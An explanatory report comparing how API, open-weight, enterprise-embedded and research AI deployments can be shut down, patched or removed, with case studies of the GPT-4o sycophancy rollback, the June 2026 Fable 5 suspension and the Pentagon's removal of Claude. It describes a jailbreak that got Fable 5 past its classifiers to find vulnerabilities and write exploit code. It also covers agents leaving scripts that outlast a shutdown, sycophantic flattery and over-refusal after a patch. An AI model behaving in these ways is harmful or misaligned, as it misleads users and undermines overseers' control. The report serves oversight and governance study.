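# Shutting down, patching and removing deployed AI systems: API services, open-weight models, company-embedded systems and research deployments compared

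## What does it mean to contain a deployed AI system, and who is able to do it?

Containing a deployed AI system means limiting the harm from a system that people already use, by shutting it down, patching it or removing it. This is the sense used in incident response, the part of computer security that deals with faults and break-ins after they happen. AI researchers sometimes use the word to mean keeping an experimental AI inside a sealed test environment, which is a separate problem.

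Deployed AI systems may need to be contained because testing before release misses some problems. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident response plan for AI developers, argues that tests cover only some of the uses people will find for a general-purpose model, and that some harms appear only when the model interacts with hostile users or other companies' software. Models can also become more capable after release without any retraining, because users discover better ways of prompting them or connect them to outside tools, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

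What anyone can then do about it depends mostly on who holds a copy of the model and whose computers run it.

### Weights, inference and hosts

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs, and the trained model is, in practice, a file of these numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the original developer's involvement or knowledge.

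Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, which happens every time someone types a question into a chatbot. The host is the party whose computers run the model, and it is often not the developer. O'Brien and colleagues report that most large deployments run on cloud companies' computers.

Shevlane (2022) centres the argument of *Structured Access* on the fact that a file of model weights is both information and a tool. As information, the weights can be inspected, copied and shared. On the right computer, they can also do tasks such as writing the end of an essay or sorting social media posts by their politics. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the weights, and can later withdraw that access. Once the developer gives out the weights, it can't take them back, and anyone who receives them can pass them on.

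The weights are also only part of what a user interacts with. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing to the model GPT-5. Many such systems include a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. A host can make the classifier stricter without changing the main model's weights. Someone who downloads only the weights has no classifier unless they install one.

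### The four deployment modes

In an API-only deployment, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and users send requests over a network through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. For example, a customer's program sends text to Anthropic's Claude 4 and receives text back, but the customer never has a copy of the model.

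An open-weight deployment lets other people download the weights and run them without the developer's involvement, as Meta does with Llama 4. The press often calls such models open source, but Bengio and colleagues prefer the narrower term "open-weight" because most developers withhold the training data and code, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. The missing training data hardly matters for containment, since the weights alone are enough to run, alter and share the model. A derivative is a model made by further training, compressing or merging another model's weights. Deleting the original model does not affect its derivatives.

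In an enterprise-embedded deployment, an organisation has built a model into its own software and procedures. For example, a retailer's customer-service chatbot might run on another company's model. The retailer may call that model remotely or run a copy inside its own network, perhaps an air-gapped one with no connection to the public internet. Either way, other programs and the staff's working habits come to rely on the model.

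A research-only deployment is used for study or demonstration, usually on a few machines. Typically, a university group loads a model onto its own computers for an experiment. Access can be even narrower. Shevlane recounts that in 2020 DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about coronavirus proteins without building an interface for them to query the model.

One model can be deployed in several of these ways at once. The same Llama 4 weights can run on an enthusiast's workstation, behind a cloud company's paid API, inside a hospital's records software and in a university laboratory. The cloud company can cut off its own customers immediately, but nobody can do the same to the enthusiast.

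Models can also move from one deployment mode to another, sometimes without the developer intending it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in a more orderly way in 2019, publishing four successively larger versions over nine months while it studied possible harms.

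### Two earlier ideas: the release gradient and structured access

Solaiman's paper places the ways of releasing a model on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but they also make its risks harder to control. Restricting downloads to approved people gives the developer only limited control, because researchers share files within their circles and the developer can't monitor this.

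The gradient measures how much of a model outsiders receive, but not how deeply a customer has built the model into its work, which can matter just as much for containment. Two customers may use the same API, one for an occasional summary and the other for its entire claims department. Switching the model off takes the developer the same effort in both cases, but it disrupts the second customer far more.

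Shevlane proposes that developers take a position on this gradient called structured access, in which they keep the weights and offer controlled, arm's-length use of the model. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering or rebuilding the model to remove the use controls. Use controls are weak without them, since a user with the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer trained it not to do.

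Partial restrictions on a published model tend to fail for the same reason. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online. Shevlane says a developer could keep some power to revoke access by protecting a local copy with a licence key that expires, but considers this less secure than keeping the model in the cloud. The developer also could not see what users were doing.

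### Shutdown, patch and removal

Shutdown stops a model from answering requests, for some users or all. A patch fixes a fault while the system stays in use, and can be a new filter, new instructions or new weights. A patch that returns the system to an earlier version is called a rollback. Removal takes a model out of every system and store that holds it or depends on it.

Shutting down a simple program on a single computer is nearly the same as removing it, but with AI models the two can be very different. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling two models for all customers on the day the order arrived. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a March 2026 order that allowed 180 days for removal. A developer's shutdown takes effect on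 the developer's machines, but it leaves in place the customer software that calls the model, the instructions written for it, and the procedures that depend on its answers.

Shutting down, patching and removing a system also differ in what they achieve. A customer can remove a model that the developer still sells to others. A patch can fix a fault but leave the customer as dependent as before. Shutting down a system cannot recall outputs that have already left it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a user designing a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Disabling the account may be enough to contain the incident if the developer acts early. If the user has already circulated the design, the developer has failed to contain that incident, though tighter restrictions may still stop others from repeating it.

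They reserve the word "containment" for this quick work of stopping the spread, and call repairing the underlying fault "remediation". Both count as containment in the broader sense of limiting harm from a live system. Remediation is usually slower, because the developer may have to change the model itself and then test whether the repair worked and whether it caused new faults.

### The range of deployment corrections

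A deployment correction is any restriction a developer places on a model after release, from blocking one user to shutting the model down completely. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five groups.

| What the correction limits | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access open only for an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to outside programs, end users, or applications built on the model |
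| Capabilities | Filter outputs; shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once); reset sessions; withdraw fine-tuning (further training by customers); limit autonomous action; try to train out a dangerous skill |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions of the model, or cut its access to tools such as a web browser |
| Everything (shutdown) | Withdraw the model from the market, cut power to the machines, destroy the model and its associated data, or bar its return until an independent review approves it |

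Having so many options lets a company avoid using the one in the last row every time. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour, and users find that this makes AI agents (programs in which a model works through many steps on its own) practical. Journalists then discover agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company keeps the model on the market but restores the earlier hourly limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It identifies the culprits and lifts the limit some months later.

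Some entries are less solid than others. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, a common way of making it safer, steers it away from dangerous outputs but doesn't remove the underlying ability, according to a footnote in the framework. Bans on particular uses require the developer to know its customers, but people who reach a model through another company's app are hard to identify. The framework is a proposal that borrows from cybersecurity and other industries and illustrates its procedures with invented incidents.

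The toolkit suits models that users reach through an interface controlled by the developer or another upstream party. Its largest limitation, which O'Brien and colleagues state in the abstract, is that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for openly released models. Nearly every measure in the table depends on requests passing through a machine the developer can control, and requests to a downloaded or stolen copy do not. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction for patches. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't guarantee that users will adopt it.

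Cloud companies run open-weight models as well as closed ones, so they may be able to shut down a deployment that the developer cannot. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could detect a harmful deployment, help trace the customer behind it, and enforce a shutdown. Conversely, a business partner with its own copy of a closed model's weights could keep running the model after the developer has stopped. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to bind such partners in advance to follow any decision to restrict or withdraw the model.

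### Five measures for comparing the modes

We can compare the modes by who can act, how long the action takes, how much of the problem it addresses, whether anyone can confirm that it worked, and how much it harms other people.

Who has the legal authority to contain a system and who is practically able to do it are separate questions. A developer may have the right to withdraw a model but no way to do so, while a cloud company that could stop it may not know that the model is causing harm.

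Response time is hard to measure because the clock can start when the harm begins, when somebody notices it, or when somebody decides to act, and these moments may be weeks apart. When a system fails quickly, people have little time to deliberate. In 2012, a fault in trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues use this example to argue for some automatic triggers. In one of their scenarios, the system cuts off all but a few essential users once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory.

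Coverage is the share of running copies or users that a measure reaches. A company can count these when the model runs only on its own servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody knows the total number of copies, because download counts don't show how many copies people later deleted, duplicated or turned into derivatives.

Checking whether containment worked ranges from trivial to very hard. Sending a request to a particular server and seeing whether an answer comes back is enough to confirm a shutdown there. A patch is harder to verify, because a filter that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. Only someone who knows everywhere the model was in use can confirm its removal, which is a good reason for developers to follow O'Brien and colleagues' advice and keep records of who has access, who holds a full copy, and where each model runs.

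A shutdown can also break applications for customers who did nothing wrong, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They want developers and customers to agree beforehand on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software, or human staff. A substitute model can still fail if it has a shorter context window, because it will reject prompts that the original accepted. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, before other products depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products do.

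## How quickly can an API-only service be shut down or patched?

The developer of an API-only service can change some settings within minutes and cut off every user within a few hours. Repairs take longer. In the best-documented cases, going back to an earlier version of a model took about a day, while a new filter took up to two and a half weeks, including the time needed to satisfy the government. These figures come from a handful of incidents in 2025 and 2026, and part of the delay in each came from people deciding what to do.

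### The path of a request

When a customer's program sends a question to a model, the service checks which account it comes from and whether that account has used up its allowance. If the question then passes a filter, the service adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends the text to a particular version of the model running on a server. Another filter may screen the answer before the customer receives it. Details vary between companies, but the developer can step in at any of these points.

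Blocking an account only requires a change to the list of who may use the service. One documented case involves Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company offered only to approved organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because of its strong hacking skills. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government asked Anthropic in the spring of 2026 to cut off a global telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic said that it did so quickly. Officials reportedly suspected a South Korean telecoms firm on the approved list of having ties to China. Some news outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. No one has given a more precise time than the source's "quickly".

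That ban probably held because Anthropic had a short list of approved organisations, so the company couldn't sign up again under another name. The operator of a public service knows much less about its users. According to Google Cloud's *Fable 5* page, customers must accept a safety addendum and answer questions about their company and intended use before they can enable Fable 5, the public counterpart to Mythos 5. The answers may help a host decide which companies to block, but they provide little information about the individual employees using a company's account. That lack of information mattered a great deal in June 2026.

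Providers can also change usage limits quickly, which makes mistakes easy. On 17 July, a faulty rule required paid usage credits for Fable 5 and stopped users from selecting the model until Anthropic corrected the error. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #5648*, an archived copy of Anthropic's service notices, shows a fix 16 minutes after the first notice and the end of the incident after 1 hour and 11 minutes.

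How quickly a developer can fix a problem with a filter depends on whether it already has a classifier that recognises the problem. It can make an existing classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a request, but a classifier for a new kind of misuse needs examples, training and testing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests.

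The developer can rewrite the system prompt in an evening because it is only text. Replacing the model's weights takes longer because the host has to move a lot of traffic to another version without interrupting the service. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote a system prompt and also replaced a model's weights.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

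OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff watched early usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began moving everyone back to the previous version. This took around 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

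OpenAI released a partial patch on the day it recognised the problem and the full one about two days later. Users had the faulty version for roughly four days, and OpenAI took about half of that time to discover the problem.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it released the model.

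OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. A rollback allowed it to restore a version it already knew and investigate afterwards, whereas retraining the model to correct the fault would have required understanding it first.

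### Dated versions, retirement notices and resellers

ChatGPT's users had no say in either the update or the rollback. Businesses that build software on a model usually want more stability, so model developers also offer dated versions. For example, a request that names "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" goes to OpenAI's version of that date even after newer ones appear. This practice, called pinning, protects customers from surprises like the April update, but corrected weights don't reach them until someone changes the name in the request. The model developer can still tighten the filters around the old version, but it has to retire the old weights to move everyone off them.

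Retirement normally comes with several weeks' notice. GitHub offers several companies' models in its coding assistant, Copilot. On 31 July 2026, it announced that it would withdraw six of them on 1 September, and suggested replacements for each (GitHub, 2026). Individual subscribers on annual plans could keep one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Users of the older Claude Sonnet 4 had similar notice, from 31 March to 6 May. GitHub asked them to update their workflows and integrations by then, and warned that some administrators might have to enable the replacement model themselves.

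The company removed the old model without any action by customers. It gives them notice so that they can prepare, and in an emergency it could skip the notice period.

GitHub is one of many companies through which people use a developer's models. The largest are cloud companies. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, launched Fable 5 on both its own Amazon Bedrock service and a version of Anthropic's platform. Software companies build the model into products such as note-taking apps, sometimes through another company's gateway, which passes requests on to many models. Any of these companies can withdraw a model from its own customers. Copilot's business customers could also control access, because GitHub left Fable 5 off until an administrator turned it on. To stop a model everywhere, however, a developer needs the cloud hosts to act as well, and the software and gateway companies have to deal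 with the consequences.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fullest test of this came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers meant to stop users from accessing the model's hacking skills.

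Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described it to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time on the Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

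Lutnick used export control law to forbid Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, a requirement described in *Harvard Law Review*. The ban applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The order would have let Americans keep their access, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. If the order had listed specific accounts, Anthropic could have blocked only those.

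### When the cut-off reached each platform

Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 8:50 pm Eastern time, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) shows the notice at 12:50 am on 13 June, and IsDown (2026), another outage tracker, lists it in UTC, which is four hours ahead of Eastern time in summer. The Next Web (2026) reports that the suspension covered the Claude.ai website, the API, and the work tools Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

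AWS followed at 9:26 pm. In a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), it told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. The models were offline by about 10 pm, according to Axios and to Herrera and Nolan.

A notice records when a company told its customers, which may be somewhat before or after it served the last request. The public evidence therefore puts the main cut-off between about 8:50 and 10 pm, three and a half to a little over four and a half hours after the order. The shutdown took up to nine hours if measured from the 1 pm telephone call, and about a day if measured from when Jassy spoke to Bessent.

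Other companies reacted through the night. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that the note-taking company Notion disabled Fable 5 at 3:04 am, presumably UTC. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that the web-hosting company Netlify reported failed requests at 8:25 am UTC.

| Platform | Notice of the cut-off (US Eastern time) | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
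| Anthropic's own apps and API | 8:50 pm, 12 June | 3 h 29 min |
| Amazon Bedrock | 9:26 pm, 12 June | 4 h 5 min |
| Notion | 11:04 pm, 12 June | 5 h 43 min |
| Netlify's gateway | 4:25 am, 13 June | 11 h 4 min |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June, hour unclear | Unclear |
| GitLab | 13 June, hour unclear | Unclear |
| Vercel's gateway, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry | Unclear | Unclear |

Once Anthropic and the cloud hosts had stopped running Fable 5, any request sent through Netlify would have failed, so people were not still using the model at four in the morning. The later entries show companies further along the chain cleaning up their own services after the shutdown.

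After access to Claude Fable 5 was suspended, the software-development platform GitLab had to write and release a fix that removed the model from its products. GitLab's incident ticket, *2026-06-13* (2026), records that everyone who selected Fable in its chat tool got an error, and that the failed requests caused sustained high error rates in GitLab's services. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told its customers that it did not know if or when the model would return.

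### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials were worried mainly about the hacking abilities behind Fable 5's filters. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

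The letter cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. But Lutnick did not explain why that danger called for these restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, mentions a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

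Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. When the company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings.

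Anthropic has better evidence than the government about the reported technique, though most of it comes from Anthropic's own tests and from an expert it chose to consult. If much weaker models can do the same thing, the jailbreak gave attackers very little. The government could still reasonably worry that a filter that has failed once without causing harm may cause harm when it fails again. Anthropic expects that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

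Anthropic and the administration disagreed over what to do about that prospect. Anthropic wanted to keep the model available, make serious jailbreaks rare and difficult, and use monitoring to catch those that succeeded. The administration wanted the model off the market until the company had fixed the known vulnerability.

### The new filter and the return

Mythos 5 came back first, for a limited group. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to serve a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to restore access for its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic could now comply by checking accounts against the list, which it could not do when the rule depended on nationality.

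The government lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own customers on 1 July. Herrera and Nolan reported on the evening of 18 June that both models were still offline and the talks were unfinished, although some web pages give that date for the return.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

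The patch took at most 18 days, the time between the order and its withdrawal. That period also included negotiations and government testing, and Anthropic has not said how much of it went into training the classifier. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), besides the filter, Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if it did not.

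The patch is narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the model can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, since the classifier only detects the request and sends it elsewhere. The patch also had side effects. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding work.

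Restarting the model on the cloud platforms was patchier than stopping it. Anthropic promised only that it would restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. In *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried the model at 2:50 am Eastern time on 1 July. AWS listed it as active in five regions, compared with two at launch. A request through the US route worked, but requests through the global route returned errors, and a separate interface did not recognise the model's name. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot later that day, and Notion closed its incident that evening.

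To settle future disputes over a jailbreak's severity faster, Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to make use of it, and how easily others could obtain it. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides could not agree on whether they had an emergency. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

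### Relying on the developer to cooperate

Every step in the June suspension depended on companies doing what they were told. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines this dependence more generally. It lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI systems while they run, and rates how ready each one is, using documentation from four vendors. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially.

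The rating establishes only that the technology exists, not that a regulator could trust the result. Ansari finds that the readiness holds only where the deployer cooperates and the users have low to medium capability, and rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These are largely one researcher's judgements. A second rater independently scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one point more cautious on the other two.

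On 12 June, the government demanded a shutdown at 1 pm but could not turn the models off itself. They kept running until Anthropic turned them off that evening. A company willing to risk the penalties could have held out longer, although AWS and the other cloud hosts might then have acted without it.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

A shutdown cannot recall earlier outputs, so whatever Fable 5 produced between 9 and 12 June remained wherever users had put it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, so it could search recent records for signs of misuse and perhaps warn a victim.

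Agents leave more behind after a shutdown because they act as well as answer. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page describes a model that can work on its own for days and hand parts of a job to subordinate agents. Cutting off an agent doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the changes it has made to a customer's database. An abrupt stop can also add to the damage. For example, an agent might be moving patient records between systems, deleting each batch from the old system before checking the new one. If it is cut off partway, someone has to work out which records are where without the agent's help.

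An agent can start processes that don't need the model to keep running. For example, it might write an ordinary script and schedule it to run every night on a customer's server. The script will keep running after the developer shuts the model down, and the developer may not know it exists.

Notion's response in June is a milder example of the same thing. When Fable 5 became unavailable, Notion switched the custom agents that had used it to Opus 4.8, and they kept running. This spared customers some trouble, and the government had no objection to Opus 4.8. But if a future fault lies in an agent's instructions, or in false information the agent has saved, switching models will not fix it.

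*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes distributed systems and the problem of detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. Both apply even to the nightly script. Whoever runs the server can delete it in seconds, but they first have to know it's there, which requires a record of what the agent did on their machines.

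## Why does it take months to remove a model from an organisation's systems?

An organisation that removes a model has to find every program, saved prompt and office routine that relies on it, including forgotten nightly scripts, and then find another way to do the work. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took a little over seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, although installing a different model on the same machines takes minutes. Most of the public evidence about removal comes from this case, because Anthropic sued and the lawsuits made internal memos and sworn statements public.

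### Three kinds of embedding

The simplest way to embed a model is to have company software call a vendor's API. The vendor can refuse the requests, and the customer can delete its access key or block the vendor's address at its firewall. The vendor also updates the model the software uses, unless the customer has pinned a dated version.

A customer can also run a model in its own cloud account, using computing rented from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft and its own security settings. If the cloud company offers the model as a managed service, it holds the weights and installs new versions, and the developer may have to ask it to cut anyone off, as Anthropic asked AWS in June. If the customer has loaded open weights onto rented machines, the customer updates the model itself, and the cloud company can stop the model only by stopping the machines.

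Cloud companies can also choose which customers to serve. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Department of War, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*.

On an air-gapped network, the developer can't reach the model. Only the people who run the network can stop it or approve and install a new version. The Pentagon's classified networks are the best-documented example. Palantir, a defence software company, worked with Anthropic to host Claude on them, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains.

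| Kind of embedding | Who can stop the model | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|
| Company software that calls a vendor's API | The vendor, its cloud host or the customer | The vendor; the customer chooses when to leave a pinned version, until the vendor retires it |
| Model in the customer's own cloud account | The customer or the cloud company; the developer usually acts through the cloud company | The cloud company for a managed service; the customer for open weights it loaded itself |
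| Model on an air-gapped network | The customer, or a contractor that runs the network for it | The customer and its contractors, once the developer has supplied a new version |

A large organisation may have all three. The Pentagon, for instance, ran Claude on classified networks, while many of its contractors called it through APIs. In every case the customer and its suppliers have to remove the model themselves, since nobody else knows which of their programs and habits depend on it.

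### The order of 27 February

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its own targets.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that at 3:47 pm on Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that Anthropic would keep supplying his department for no more than six months while the department moved to another provider.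 The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Civilian agencies cut off access within days. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked Claude that same Friday. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and by the end of that week it was gone from the Treasury's systems. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security asked for firewall blocks.

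Besides blocking access, agencies had to replace Claude where their work depended on it. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the orders on 26 March, so these agencies never had to show how long a full replacement would take.

The Pentagon's own instructions came in a memo from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. CBS News dates the memo to 6 March and Lin's order to 5 March. Davies gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and gave contractors the same time to stop using them in Pentagon work. Only she could grant an exemption. To get one, a unit had to show that the activity was mission-critical, directly supported national security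 operations and had no viable alternative, and it had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. It is unclear how many exemptions she granted, if any.

### What depended on Claude

The most important system involved was Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting, reports that analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

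Palantir negotiated its deal to use Anthropic's tools in the second half of 2024, according to Judson, Wingrove and Eastland in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*. The dependence therefore developed in less than two years.

Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report that Military Times carried in March. To remove Claude, Palantir would have to put in another model and rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers stood to lose agents they had made to sift large amounts of data. One official said some people were already searching datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job Claude had done before.

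Many staff did not want to switch. An IT contractor said that career technical staff hated the move because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI, and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows, which presumably added to the work that would later have to be redone. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

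Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest forecast. Replacement systems would need new certification for classified or military networks, which he said could take 12 to 18 months. By his estimate, the Pentagon would have missed its deadline by at least six months.

### Claude inside contractors' products

The Pentagon also ordered its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic and to begin winding down that reliance. Some could do so quickly. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, according to Lin's order.

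Some organisations could not easily tell what they had to remove. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) gives the example of a contractor whose staff all use a third-party tool that contains Claude. The contractor may never have dealt with Anthropic, yet contractors across the defence industry have been asked to certify that they do not use its products.

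Software that Claude helped to write keeps running without the model. Government lawyers told the California court that the supply chain risk designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's note, records this position and adds that the Pentagon could still forbid the practice by other means. On the government's reading, a contractor could therefore remove every call to Claude but keep the code Claude had helped to write.

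The Pentagon banned Claude completely instead of examining its uses one by one and keeping the harmless ones. The federal appeals court in Washington later accepted that a "clean break" avoided the delay, cost and uncertainty of going system by system. With a complete ban, an organisation doesn't have to decide which uses to keep, but it still has to find them all.

### Two hundred and twenty days

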